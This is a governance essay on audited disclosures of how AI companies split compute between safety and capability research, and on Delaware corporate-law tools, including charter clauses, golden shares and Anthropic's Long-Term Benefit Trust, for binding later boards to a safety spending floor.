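In November 2026, the AI Futures Project published *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland 2026), a detailed proposal for AI companies to report regularly how much compute they devote to each use and for outside auditors to verify the reports. The group mainly wants to slow the development of more capable AI, so it designed the reports chiefly to measure capability research. They would also be the most developed way so far to check a safety share.

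In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) set out a process that starts with the company building a database of all the compute it uses. For each research job, the database would list its owner, the chip type and chip-hours, the time window, the code and data, and links to any other jobs or AI agents it started. For customers' use, it would list the model, the amount of text processed and whether any of it feeds back into training.

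The company then converts the hours on different chips into a common unit and sorts the jobs into categories, using both AI systems and people. It also estimates how much compute was idle, including spares, downtime and new racks not yet in use. Dean and Larsen give an illustrative result.

| Category | What it includes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | Training more capable models, experiments on algorithms and data, and internal use of AI for these | 64% |
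| Other research | Research with minimal effect on capabilities | 4% |
| Safeguard classifiers | Models that check for misuse | 4% |
| Serving customers | Use through apps and programming interfaces | 19% |
| Customer use fed back into training | Customer use that the company trains on, directly or after paraphrasing | 2% |
| Idle | Compute that is switched off or not in use | 7% |

Next, the company would publish a report on the allocation, perhaps every two weeks. The report would explain how the company and its auditor reached the figures, give an estimated error rate and list any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects outside capability research, with each project's chance of selection proportional to its compute. Finally, an outside auditor would verify the report.

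The sample would be a good test for large-scale relabelling. If a tenth of the compute in the "other research" category were really going to capability research, and readers could recognize such projects from their descriptions, they would have about a 96 percent chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of finding at least one in a sample of 30. If only a fiftieth were mislabelled, the chance would be about 45 percent, though it would rise over successive reports. The test depends heavily on the descriptions, because a company that mislabels a project can also describe it misleadingly.

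The 4 percent for other research is not a safety share. Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it also improves safety, so the 64 percent includes some safety research. Research that does little for capabilities may also do nothing for safety. Westover and Sheffield, for example, exclude some narrow product development from capability research. A company using these disclosures to prove that it had kept a safety promise would need to divide the 4 percent further by each project's purpose.

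### How a company could cheat

Lifland divides the auditor's task in two. The auditor has to confirm that the company is using its visible compute as claimed and is not using other, hidden compute.

Dean and Larsen identify seven kinds of attack on their basic method, most of them at the stage where the company logs its jobs. But two of the attacks that worry them most come later. In one, the company relies on external compute. AI Futures Project explains that another firm could, as a customer, use the company's model to generate training data and then send the data back. The company's own logs would show only a paying customer. The group proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on their customers' data. In the other attack, the company misclassifies capability research as something else, which is the relabelling problem again.

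Neither attack requires anyone to lie outright. If a company rewards managers for a higher safety figure, they will tend to find safety purposes in projects they already wanted to do. Dean and Larsen recommend that companies state in each report that they are not doing either of these things, so that a company doing them would at least have to make a false statement rather than stay silent. They also think a company's chief executive and board would check its figures more carefully if they had to vouch for them publicly.

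Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown when companies have strong reasons to cheat. With extra measures, they think auditors could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all compute, the error is small compared with the 64 percent used for capability research but larger than the 4 percent used for other research. An auditor could then confirm that a lab had cut capability research by a quarter but not that it had doubled safety research, because commitments about smaller categories need more precise audits.

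The proposal also depends on the penalty for misreporting. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies start by reporting in the safety framework that large AI developers must publish under SB 53, a California law. The law allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025). Anthropic spent that much on compute roughly every half hour in the first half of 2026. Dean and Larsen want the reports to move to financial disclosures, or to regulation with stronger penalties, as soon as possible.

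### What companies have disclosed

Anthropic has disclosed the most about its spending because it plans to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26, is still a preliminary prospectus. Gan quotes its description of Anthropic's compute as "a single, fungible pool" that the company directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. If the chips are interchangeable, none of them belongs to the safety team. An inspector would need records of which jobs ran on the chips to confirm a safety share, because counting machines in a data center would not show it.

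Others have used accounting figures in the prospectus to estimate how Anthropic divides its compute spending. Serving paying customers took 27 percent of the compute bill in the first half of 2026, so Gan estimates that at least 73 percent went to other uses. Tom's Hardware also subtracts up to $640 million for people who use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for free, which leaves at least 66 percent for training, research and internal use. The estimates differ by seven points, mainly because Gan's includes free users, which shows how the choice of base can change a reported share. Neither estimate separates safety research from capability research.

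The Indian Express gives the most direct figure for safety, 6 percent of Anthropic's research and development compute in one sample week. If research and development took between 66 and 73 percent of all Anthropic's compute that week, safety research took about 4 percent of the total. This is a rough estimate because it combines a week of compute with six months of spending. It suggests that Dean and Larsen's illustration is realistic, since their 4 percent for other research is also about 6 percent of the research compute in their example. But one week could easily be unusual, and a company that promised a safety share should not be able to choose which week it reports.

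OpenAI's figures are less informative. Investor.bg's *Какво се крие зад финансите на OpenAI и Anthropic преди предстоящите IPO-та* relays, in Bulgarian, a Wall Street Journal report on confidential documents that OpenAI had shown investors. In them, OpenAI expected to spend $121 billion on compute for AI research in 2028, a forecast that covers all research, not only safety. The documents also gave OpenAI's profitability with and without this research compute, so the company can evidently separate research from other compute spending for investors. The New Yorker's figure of 1 to 2 percent came from interviews and covered only the Superalignment team.

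Some other numbers are assumptions. Gan's model starts with 50 percent of compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers, a split he uses to compare policies and did not measure at any company. Headcounts are not much better. The count of roughly 25 people for OpenAI's Superalignment team does not measure how many chips they could use, and it leaves out anyone who worked on safety elsewhere in the company.

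### What an auditor can check

A financial auditor can already match a company's compute bill to its contracts, invoices and payments, and test how the company divides that bill between serving customers and research. It could also check payroll records to see how many people the company employs on a safety team. But it can't determine a safety share from an invoice, because a bill for 10,000 chips looks the same whether the company used them to train a new model or to test an old one for deception.

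To go further, the auditor needs the job logs and can use the invoices to help check whether those logs are complete. Ten thousand chips running for two weeks provide 3.36 million chip-hours. If the logs account for only 3.06 million, including idle time, the auditor should ask what happened to the other 300,000. Financial records could also reveal some of the work done on external compute, since a company normally pays a contractor for training data, but they would miss data that a partner supplied as a favor.

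The logs will have gaps because some customers have agreements that stop the AI company from retaining what they send, and Dean and Larsen would not record transcripts for those customers. The auditor would see how much compute such a customer used but not what it was for. The company could also falsify its logs. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a way to rely on them less, by capturing evidence that identifies each forward pass (one run of data through a model) and ties it to the hardware that ran it and the time it ran. This would make it harder to invent or hide a job, but it would not reveal whether a researcher had run the job for safety. AI Futures Project thinks that auditors embedded in the company, with government enforcement, should be enough within one country, and would keep more elaborate hardware checks for international agreements.

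The auditor could also check how fast the company's models improve. If a lab reported moving half its capability research to safety but its models kept improving just as fast, the auditor would have reason to recheck how the lab classified its research. AI Futures Project recommends measuring capabilities for much the same reason. According to Zvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI has suggested tracking progress with the perplexity of its base models, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Continued progress wouldn't prove cheating, because better algorithms could also sustain it after an honest cut.

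Few companies have anything like this in place. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies and gave seven a zero for involving internal auditors. The scores cover only what companies wrote down, so some may do more in practice. Arrangements for outside evaluators are less settled than those for financial auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to embed independent evaluators. In October 2026, however, a CNBC report republished by Formosa Deportiva, *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, found that nobody had settled who would pay the evaluators, how much they could see or whom they would report to. OpenAI had just fired three employees, two of whom believed it was for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information.

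An evaluator can also have good access without being free to publish what it finds. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR disclosed that the public version omitted some of the findings behind its conclusions, and Anthropic had redacted the analysis of what might slow the research down. A company may have good reasons to keep such details secret, but a safety share is a single percentage and exposes much less. An agreement with an auditor could protect the company's code and research plans while giving the auditor an unconditional right to publish the share, the method behind it and any objection to the company's figures.

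## What corporate law lets one board impose on the next

If an auditor finds that a Delaware company has cut its safety share, the company can usually reply that its directors were entitled to do so. Under section 141(b) of the state's corporation law, a majority of the directors is normally enough to hold a meeting, and a majority of those present decides unless the charter or bylaws require more. On a board of five, three directors can meet and two of them can repeal a safety budget that all five of their predecessors approved. The earlier board can't prevent this by stating in its resolution that only a unanimous vote may repeal it, because a resolution can't change the voting rule.

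Some boards have tried to bind their successors by agreement instead. The charter of one Delaware foundation allowed three to five trustees and let those in office at the time fill any vacancy. In 1952 the trustees agreed in advance who would succeed each of them, and in 1972 the trustees then in office also agreed to keep the board at four members. In *Chapin v. Benwood Foundation* (1979), the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears corporate disputes, held that the trustees could not use an agreement to give up their power to choose successors or set the board's size.

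Laster (2024), a judge of the same court, compared twenty decisions, including *Chapin*, in *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company* to work out what a board may promise. Read literally, section 141(a) would forbid any limit on a board except those in the statute or the charter, but every contract limits a board to some degree.

### Quickturn and the newly elected board

In 1998 Mentor Graphics was trying to buy Quickturn against the wishes of its directors, and to replace them. Quickturn had a rights plan, or poison pill, which makes a hostile takeover ruinously expensive by letting every stockholder except the bidder buy new shares at a discount. A board can normally cancel the plan, so a bidder's best hope is often to get a friendlier board elected. Quickturn's directors therefore added a term that would stop any newly elected board, for six months, from cancelling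 the plan to make a deal with the bidder. They also changed the bylaws to delay special stockholder meetings, according to the court's opinion, published by FindLaw.

In *Quickturn v. Shapiro*, the Delaware Supreme Court struck down a six-month limit on a newly elected board's power to act on a possible sale of the company. The court reasoned that a new board has full power to manage the company unless the charter limits it, and Quickturn's charter did not. The limit was temporary and covered only one decision, but the court still found it invalid because that decision was fundamentally important to stockholders.

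If a board feared a less cautious successor and passed a resolution forbidding it to cut the safety share for six months, the resolution would probably fail in the same way. The board's lawyers could argue that a compute budget matters less to stockholders than a sale does, but that would be hard to argue at Anthropic, given how much it spends on compute.

### Contracts that outlast a board

A board can still narrow its successors' choices through ordinary business decisions. In *Grimes v. Donald* (1996), a stockholder challenged an employment agreement that let the chief executive leave and collect up to $20 million if he decided in good faith that the board had unreasonably interfered with his management. The stockholder argued that the directors had given up control because they could no longer afford to interfere. The trial judge called the term "ill-conceived" but rejected the claim,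 and the Delaware Supreme Court agreed. The justices remarked that a board that has decided to make bricks is less free to make bottles. Any use of scarce resources rules out others, and directors do not give up their authority merely by choosing one.

The directors in *Grimes* could still overrule their chief executive if they were willing to pay, but a large enough payment can take away that choice. In *Politan v. Masimo* (2023), the chief executive could claim as much as $1 billion if two directors were replaced. The court let a challenge proceed because the threat of that payment might have stopped the board from nominating anyone new.

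An AI company's board can therefore buy chips for a safety laboratory, sign a three-year research contract with a university, or promise generous severance to safety researchers. Later directors inherit these obligations. Their duties to stockholders do not give them "Houdini-like powers to escape from valid contracts", a phrase Laster quotes from an earlier case. They can break the contract and pay damages, so the drafter has to set the amount carefully. In the earlier example of a lab and its rival, a penalty above 3 was enough to deter the lab from diverting its chips. A penalty of 300 would deter it no better and would invite the argument that the board had no real choice left.

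### Moelis and the legislature's answer

Ken Moelis took his investment bank public in 2014. The day before its shares began trading, he and the company signed an agreement that required the board to get his written consent for eighteen kinds of action, including adopting the annual budget, appointing senior officers and borrowing more than $20 million. The board could not terminate the agreement. When a pension fund challenged it in court, Moelis owned about 6.5 percent of the company's equity and held 40.4 percent of the votes.

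The company argued that all contracts restrict a board, so striking down this one would put every supply contract and loan in doubt. It relied on *Sample v. Morgan* (2007), in which the court had allowed a company to promise a large investor that it would issue no new shares for five years without his consent. The judge in that case thought that directors need to be able to make credible commitments, and that courts could deal with abuses by asking whether the directors had been loyal.

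Laster replied that judges can tell agreements about who governs the company from commercial contracts, even if some cases are close. By his reading, courts had struck down limits only in governance agreements, never in purely commercial contracts. Several features suggest a governance agreement, though none is decisive alone. The other party is usually an insider, such as a stockholder or director. There is no obvious exchange of goods, services or credit, and the agreement often has no end date. If the company breaks it, the natural remedy is an order to comply, rather than the damages usually awarded for breach of a commercial contract.

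Once a court decides that an arrangement outside the charter concerns governance, it asks whether the arrangement substantially limits the directors' freedom to use their own judgment in managing the company. Laster held that the eighteen consent rights, taken together, plainly limited it that much. He did not decide whether a right to approve the budget would have been invalid by itself, so his ruling left some doubt about whether a narrower veto over cuts to safety spending would be valid.

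The Delaware legislature responded within months by adding section 122(18) to the corporation law. The new section lets a company contract with current or prospective stockholders to restrict its actions or to require someone's approval before it acts, despite section 141(a). The company must receive something in return, though the board decides how much is enough. A court won't enforce any term that conflicts with the charter or would be unlawful in one. The amendment did not apply to lawsuits already pending, so the Moelis case continued under the old law.

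*Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement* (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court overturned Laster's decision in January 2026 because the fund had sued too late, almost nine years after the company signed the agreement. According to Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis* (2026), the justices did not decide whether the consent rights were valid or address the substance of the new section 122(18).

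The Supreme Court's reasoning depended on the difference between void and voidable acts. A void act never has any effect, so nobody can defend it by arguing that a challenge came too late. A voidable act is effective until a court sets it aside. Laster (2026), in *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc.*, explains that the Court treated the Moelis terms as voidable at worst, because the company could lawfully have put them in its charter. He calls this a new test, under which courts consider what the company could have done as well as what it did.

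This helps a safety commitment that takes the form of an agreement with a stockholder. An agreement signed today would fall under section 122(18), and one that predates that amendment becomes harder for stockholders to challenge each year. It is less clear that stockholders' delay would stop a new board from objecting. In *Chapin* the trustees themselves asked the court to declare their agreement invalid, 25 years after its first version.

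### Bylaws and outside panels

Stockholders might try to protect safety spending by amending the bylaws, but the Delaware Supreme Court limited what bylaws can do in *CA v. AFSCME* (2008). A pension fund had proposed a bylaw requiring the company to repay stockholders' reasonable expenses when they ran a partly successful campaign to elect directors. The court held that a bylaw may regulate how the board makes a decision but may not dictate the decision itself. The proposed bylaw would have forced directors to repay expenses even when they had a duty to refuse. The legislature later authorized reimbursement bylaws, but the general rule remains.

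A bylaw requiring the board to spend 20 percent of compute on safety would almost certainly fail this test. A bylaw requiring the directors to vote on the safety share each quarter, with the auditor's report in front of them, would probably pass. A bylaw requiring four of five directors to approve any cut might also pass, since section 141(b) allows bylaws to require more than a simple majority. But if the charter lets the board amend the bylaws, a new board may be able to remove the requirement before making the cut.

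A company might also want an outside panel of experts to set the safety share each year. In *Field v. Carlisle* (1949), a board had agreed to let an appraiser decide, within set limits, how many shares to issue in a purchase. The court held that the directors had to have the final say. The legislature has since relaxed the rule for share issues and mergers, but the older reasoning could still apply to other decisions. A panel can safely recommend a figure, but if it is to decide the figure, even within a range of 10 to 30 percent, the charter should give it that authority.

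These cases distinguish fairly clearly between a contract and an abdication. A board may commit the company's resources in ways that later directors must honor or pay to escape, but it may not take a management decision away from them by its own act. Doing that requires a charter provision, a statute, or a stockholder contract of the kind that section 122(18) now permits. The table applies this distinction to a promise to devote a fifth of compute to safety.

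| Form of the promise | Can a later board drop it without anyone's consent? |
|---|---|
| Board resolution | Yes, by a majority vote |
| Bylaw fixing the 20 percent | Yes, because the bylaw is probably invalid |
| Bylaw requiring a special board vote for any cut | Often, if the board can amend the bylaws |
| Three-year research contract with a university | Yes, but the company would normally owe damages |
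| Contract giving a stockholder a veto over cuts | Probably not, though no court has settled the limits of section 122(18) |
| Charter clause | No, because stockholders have to approve the amendment |

### Writing a floor into the charter

The charter is the strongest of these because section 141(a) of the Delaware Code expressly lets it make exceptions to the board's authority, and even give some of the board's powers to other people. Section 102(b)(1) lets a charter include rules for managing the business and limits on the directors' powers, provided that they are "not contrary to the laws of this State", as quoted in a FindLaw article. Some features of corporate law are mandatory, so a charter can't, for example, give directors permanent seats or take away stockholders' statutory right to remove them. A founder therefore can't keep safety-minded directors in office forever, but she can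 use the charter to limit what every future director may do.

Under Section 242, the board proposes a charter amendment, and holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock must then approve it. A charter can set a higher threshold, which stockholders can remove only by the same higher vote. If an amendment would harm the special rights of one class of stock, that class gets a separate vote.

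A class of stock can consist of a single share, and Laster pointed out that Moelis could have gotten most of what he wanted through one such "golden share" with veto rights written into the charter. The board could have issued it without a new stockholder vote, because the charter already authorized the directors to create preferred stock and set its terms. An AI company's board with the same authority could issue a safety organization a share that carries a veto over cuts to safety spending or compute. Delaware courts would still ask first whether the directors had the power to issue the share, and then whether they used that power loyally. Directors who issued the share to an ally to keep their own jobs could fail the second test.

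A clause might read as follows, using the previous section's definitions of safety compute and total compute. The 10 percent figure is only an illustration.

A Delaware corporation's charter could include an article requiring it to devote at least 10 percent of its total compute to safety in every fiscal quarter. The corporation could go below this floor only with the prior written consent of the holder of a special share, the Series G Share. Changing the article, its definitions or the share's rights, whether by amendment, merger, consolidation, conversion or otherwise, would require that consent and the votes of two-thirds of the outstanding voting stock. The corporation could not merge, convert, leave Delaware or transfer substantially all its assets unless the resulting or receiving company first adopted the article and issued an equivalent share. An independent auditor would report each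 quarter's figures to all stockholders within 45 days, and any stockholder could sue for an order requiring the corporation to comply and to make up any shortfall within two quarters.

### Who could amend or escape the clause

The two-thirds vote is more demanding than it looks because it counts all outstanding stock. If 80 percent of the votes are cast, 83 percent of those must be in favor. Someone with 40.4 percent of the votes, as Moelis had, could block a change alone, while an owner with 70 percent could pass one alone. At a company with a controlling founder, the supermajority would therefore protect the floor only as long as the founder wanted it.

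The Series G share lets its holder block the change even if every other stockholder wants it. Paragraph (c) lists the definitions as well as the floor because section 242 automatically gives a class a vote on amendments that harm its own rights. If the paragraph listed only the floor, a board could argue that widening "safety compute" to include all post-training did not affect the share's rights and so did not need the holder's consent.

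A veto protects the safety floor only if its holder is willing to use it. Schelling's warning about selling a release applies here too, so the charter should forbid the holder to sell the share or accept payment for consent. The holder may face the most pressure when the company needs money. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes how new investors in a struggling startup may insist that existing preferred stockholders exchange their special shares for common stock, or that a new board take over. Investors could also make ending the safety floor a condition of their investment, knowing that the holder would have to choose between giving up the floor and letting the company fail.

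Merging is a well-known way to get around a charter. In 1936 Delaware's Supreme Court stopped a company from amending its charter to cancel dividends it already owed to preferred stockholders. Four years later the same court let another company cancel such dividends through a merger. Delaware judges treat each procedure in the statute as independent, so a protection against one does not automatically apply to another. An AI company could likewise merge with a subsidiary whose charter has no safety floor and adopt the subsidiary's charter. Paragraph (c) includes the words "merger, consolidation, conversion or otherwise" to prevent this.

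Charter provisions that give stockholders a say over mergers would probably work. Laster wrote in 2024 that a class vote on mergers is valid if properly drafted. He was unsure whether a charter could also require the board to get a stockholder's consent before approving a merger. In 2026 he wrote that the Supreme Court had since removed much of that doubt by holding broadly that nothing in the corporation law prevented a charter from including Moelis's consent rights, including the one over mergers.

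The floor needs similar wording to cover a move to another state. Since 2022, a Delaware corporation has been able to convert into a company under another state's law if a majority of its outstanding voting stock approves. Before then, every stockholder had to agree. After a move, whether the floor still bound the board would depend on the new state's law. Paragraph (d) requires the company to keep the floor when it moves, but a court in another state might read the same words differently.

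Future leaders could also leave the company intact and move the work elsewhere. If they trained the next model in a new company with the same owners, the old company could still meet its floor as its supply of chips shrank. The definition of total compute covers anyone working for the developer, so it would include a contractor but perhaps not a sister company. A careful drafter would extend the definition to every company under common control. The charter still couldn't bind an independent business that the founders started after leaving.

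Directors may ask for an exception in case the floor ever threatens the company. The Goosehead settlement, for example, lets an insurance company's board act without its founders' consent if the board reasonably determines that its fiduciary duties require this, usually after giving the founders notice and a hearing. Laster considered that standard tight, since the founders could contest the board's judgment in court. But a new board at an AI company could say that a rival's launch had left it no alternative, and the chips might be gone before a judge ruled. Paragraph (b) is safer because the holder of the Series G share decides before the company goes below the floor.

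### Who could sue

Delaware courts treat a charter as part of a contract among the company, its directors and its stockholders, so a stockholder can usually sue to enforce it. Many employees of AI companies own stock, so a safety researcher might be able to sue. She might well hesitate, since some of Kahn's sources at OpenAI feared for their shares if they spoke out. The holder of the Series G share would have less to lose by suing.

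A charter violation is also harder to excuse than a breach of an ordinary agreement. In the Moelis appeal, the justices kept a narrow category of acts that are void from the start, including acts that a charter specifically prohibits. A board that diverted safety compute might therefore be unable to argue that the stockholder had sued too late. This would help little if the suit came after the company had finished a training run, because a court cannot recover compute that has already been used. For that reason, paragraph (e) provides for a report within 45 days and for the company to make up any shortfall.

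Without that report, a stockholder would struggle to prove a violation. Delaware lets stockholders inspect company records, but in 2025 the legislature limited that right mostly to formal documents such as board minutes and materials prepared for directors. These would rarely include the job logs that show how a company used its chips.

No AI developer appears to have announced a numeric safety floor in its charter. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's outside lawyers Morley, Berger and Simmerman describe a charter that states a public purpose, creates a special class of shares to elect directors, and entitles the holders of those shares to notice of certain major decisions. They mention no minimum for safety spending, but their summary may omit such a clause, and other developers' charters may contain one. Delaware charters are public records, so anyone can check one by buying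 a copy from the state.

### What public benefit status requires

Anthropic's charter commits it to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity", according to Morley and colleagues. Section 365 of Delaware's corporation law requires its directors to balance this purpose against the other interests at stake, but does not rank them.

Public benefit corporation status gives a safety-minded board a good defense against stockholders who complain that safety research reduces profits, because the law requires directors to weigh other interests too. It gives much less protection against a later board that wants to spend less on safety. Under section 365, directors satisfy the balancing duty if they are informed and disinterested and their decision is one that some person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. A new board would very likely meet that standard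 if it cut the safety share from 20 percent to 5 and recorded that a stronger product would pay for more safety work later. A cut to zero with no discussion would be harder to defend.

Few people could sue the board in any case. Directors do not owe the balancing duty to the members of the public whom an unsafe model might harm, so those people can't enforce it. Under Section 367, only stockholders who together own at least 2 percent of the shares can sue to enforce the duty. If the company is listed on a national exchange, the threshold is 2 percent or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. In a private company worth $1 trillion, the plaintiffs would need $20 billion of stock. If it went public at the same value, they would need only $2 million. Listing the shares would therefore make it far easier to bring a suit, but it wouldn't improve the chance of winning.

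The status also requires the company to give stockholders a statement, at least every two years, on how it has promoted its public benefit. The board chooses the measures unless the charter or bylaws do, so a charter clause could also require the statement to include the audited safety share. Future directors would then have to report a cut even if nothing stopped them from making it.

Fan and Nguyen would change the law to require AI startups to have a board committee on AI safety. Every new board would then have some directors responsible for AI safety. The other directors could still outvote them, so the proposal would protect a safety budget most if the committee also had to approve any cut.

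A company can also give up public benefit status. Until 2020, a Delaware company needed the votes of two-thirds of its outstanding stock to do so. The legislature then repealed that requirement, so a company now needs only the ordinary majority for a charter amendment, unless its charter sets a higher threshold. The same reform made the status easier to adopt, and companies may be more willing to try it if they know they can leave. But a founder who relies on the status to restrain later owners should write a two-thirds requirement into the charter.

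Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, started in 2023 as a benefit corporation under Nevada law rather than Delaware's. Fan and Nguyen connect that structure, like Anthropic's, with concern about AI safety. xAI had dropped the status by May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for allegedly abandoning its mission. The change became widely known only in August 2025, when CNBC reported it from state records. Until then, people outside the company could easily have assumed that its directors still had a duty to consider the public benefit.

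## Trusts and foundations that choose the directors

Public benefit status allows directors to protect a safety budget, but by itself it leaves ordinary stockholders to choose the directors. Anthropic and OpenAI have each given another body the power to choose some or all of their directors. This approach fixes who elects the directors, but not the safety share. It relies on the directors to appoint a suitable chief executive and approve a suitable budget.

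Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted more than public benefit status, which does not make directors directly accountable to the public for how they weigh its interests against profit. Directors have a stronger reason to take an outside body's concerns seriously if that body can replace them.

The approach is also more flexible than a floor in the charter. Directors can raise the safety share when the risks grow, or move money from chips to salaries, without asking stockholders to amend the charter. They can lower the safety share just as easily, so the protection depends on the people who choose the directors.

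### How the Long-Term Benefit Trust works

Most trusts exist for the benefit of named people, who can sue if the trustees neglect them. Morley and colleagues explain that Anthropic's is a purpose trust, which trustees manage to achieve a purpose. It has no beneficiary who could complain that the trustees have done too little. The original trust agreement let the company and groups of stockholders who had held enough stock for long enough enforce its terms. But the trustees are meant to restrain these parties, who would have little reason to sue them for being too timid about safety.

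The Trust has five seats. Under the rules Anthropic published in 2023, trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. Investors therefore don't choose the trustees, but a safety budget that depends on the trustees also depends on the successors they elect. Anthropic intends trustees to be financially disinterested and to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise.

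Four of the five seats were filled in October 2026, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke once chaired the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security.

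The trustees' power comes from a single share of Class T stock, which pays them nothing, does not expire, and lets them elect and remove the Class T directors. Under the original plan, these directors would hold one of the board's five seats, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Class T directors now hold four of seven seats, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). In April 2026, according to Anthropic, the trustees used this power to appoint Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis.

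### The founders' share and the employees' votes

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. The offering raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The buyers have little say in running the company because Anthropic divided its stock into five classes.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
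|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share on general matters, 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, one share | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| F | The co-founders' company, one share | 50.1% on general matters, including the other three directors | No |
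| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Seven co-founders control the Class F share through a company called Founder LLC. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each continuing founder has one vote in the company, and Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that any four of the seven can therefore direct the share. If the founders don't reach a majority, the Class F votes split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. For example, if Class A holders split 60 to 40 in favor of a proposal, the Class F votes do too, and the proposal passes with 60 percent. A deadlock therefore doesn't help a founder defeat a popular proposal.

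The founders keep this power even if they sell or give away most of their stock, and new shares can't dilute it. It ends once Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Until then, the remaining founders hold the same 50.1 percent, and when only three are left, two of them can decide how to vote it.

According to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), the first confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus had no founders' share, and a later draft added one, the Class F share, with no fixed expiry date. The Trust kept its seats, but it now has to work alongside founders who control almost every other stockholder vote. In the filing, which Reuters saw and The Straits Times described in *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, Anthropic justified the change by calling the seven founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

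That may well be true of these seven people. The share helps them resist investors who want faster growth, and a successor who wanted to drop the public benefit purpose from the charter would need their votes. But it protects safety spending only as far as the founders want it to, and they also run the company.

### What changes when the founders leave

When the Class F share ends, Class A holders will decide general votes, including the election of the three directors the Trust does not choose. The Trust will still elect the majority of the board. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic until enough of them leave, and that the Trust will run it after that. This order suits a commitment that has to outlast the founders, because the Trust, an outside body, gains influence as they leave.

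According to a Reuters report carried by KSL, the board will divide into three groups of similar size after the Class F stock is gone, with directors serving three-year terms. Companies once used this arrangement, called a staggered board, to slow hostile takeovers, because a bidder can contest only about a third of the seats each year.

A staggered board can also slow down the trustees who are supposed to protect the mission. Under Delaware law, stockholders can remove a director with a staggered term only for cause, such as serious misconduct, unless the charter allows removal without cause. Voting for a smaller safety budget would almost certainly not count as cause. The Trust's general power to remove Class T directors is therefore much more useful if the charter lets the trustees do so without cause. Otherwise they might have to wait up to three years for a director's term to end.

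Anthropic has also planned for the loss of the Trust. According to KSL, if someone with no commitment to the mission got hold of the Class T stock, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. But a board can follow those provisions and still make deep cuts to safety research, and the stock's new owner could choose four directors willing to make them.

### Who can change the Trust

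Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch doubted from early on that the Trust had much power. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, he complained that Anthropic had not published the Trust's details and that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish it. He argued that Anthropic had not publicly shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

Anthropic had included an override because it regarded the Trust as an experiment and wanted a large enough majority of stockholders to be able to correct it without the trustees' consent. The Trust's designers planned to make an override harder as the Trust gained seats, when they expected to know more about how well it worked and the stakes would be higher.

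Longterm Wiki's *Source Check* (2026) gives some of the thresholds for changing the Trust that applied before the offering. An AI model checked them against the source text, so they deserve some caution. It reports that a change at first took either a 75 percent vote or separate majorities of the founders, the Series A investors (an early group of backers) and the other preferred stockholders. A year after the Trust's powers had fully phased in, the 75 percent threshold rose to 85 percent of all voting power. The alternative route then required approval from the holders of 75 percent of the founders' voting stock, among other approvals.

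Those figures are a poor guide to the current rules. They are based on the votes of a private company, and such companies usually convert their preferred stock into common stock when they list. According to Mowshowitz, the power to overrule the Trust has also passed to the founders, who can use it if the employees join them. How hard that would be depends on the majority of employees the charter requires. The founders could probably get half in an ordinary year, but they might not get 85 percent if the safety researchers organized against them.

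The change addresses an obvious danger in the older arrangement, under which outside investors could have contributed to a vote against the Trust and had an interest in doing so if it held back revenue. Amazon and Google each hold stakes worth more than $100 billion at the offering price, according to The Tech Portal, but their Class N shares generally have no votes. Public investors can't outvote the founders either. Stein-Perlman's objection still applies to the founders and employees, who own a lot of stock. The founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of theirs, which weakens their financial motive but doesn't remove it.

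The procedure may matter as much as the percentage. An ordinary charter amendment starts with the board, and the Trust elects most of the board. If the founders and employees must use that procedure, the four Class T directors can refuse to propose the amendment. If the charter instead lets the two groups suspend the Trust's rights directly, the directors can't stop them. A company that wants both flexibility and a durable trust could allow the direct vote but delay its effect for six months, which would give the trustees time to argue their case publicly.

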